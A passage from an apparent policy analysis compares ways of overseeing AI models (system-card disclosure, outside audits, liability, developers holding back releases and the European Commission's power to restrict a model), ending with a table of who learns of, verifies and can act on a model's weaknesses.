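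Officials may also be reluctant to use this power. Withdrawing a popular model would disrupt thousands of businesses that had built products on it, and if the evidence later turned out to be weak, the Commission would get the blame. But if it waits for better evidence, the harm may happen first. An order that blocks one risky feature, such as unsupervised access to a customer's files, would be much less disruptive and easier to reverse.

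### The mechanisms side by side

These mechanisms work better together than alone. An auditor can check a developer's claims most easily when the developer has stated them precisely in a system card, and the public benefits from the auditor's conclusions only if someone publishes them. Victims need incident reports to know whom to sue. A regulator can use a system card to decide which models to examine, though it needs the information before release to prevent the first harm.

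Disclosure also depends on audits, liability and the power to stop a release. Without an auditor, readers have to trust the developer's account. Without liability, a developer can disclose that its model endangers third parties and still leave them to bear the losses. And if nobody outside the company can restrict the model, a reader who correctly concludes that it is too dangerous can only object.

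| Mechanism | Who learns of the weakness? | Who verifies it? | Who can require a change? | When? | Main costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Anyone who reads the document | Often nobody outside the developer | Nobody | Usually on release day; later for incidents | Staff time; bad publicity; possible help to attackers |
| Outside audit | The auditor and the developer; the public if they publish | The auditor, as far as its access allows | Usually nobody, unless a law or contract provides for it | Before or after release | Hundreds of thousands to millions of dollars; risk of leaks |
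| Liability | Both sides and the court; the public in part | The court, from both sides' evidence | A court, mostly by awarding damages | After harm, though the threat can work earlier | Legal fees; long delays; less candour |
| Developer's decision to hold back a model | The developer and anyone it tells | The developer's staff, sometimes with outside testers | The developer's managers | Before release | Lost sales; users wait for improvements |
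| European Commission's power to restrict a model | The Commission and its experts | The Commission and its experts | The Commission | Usually after release | Investigations; disruption for users, especially if the Commission is wrong |
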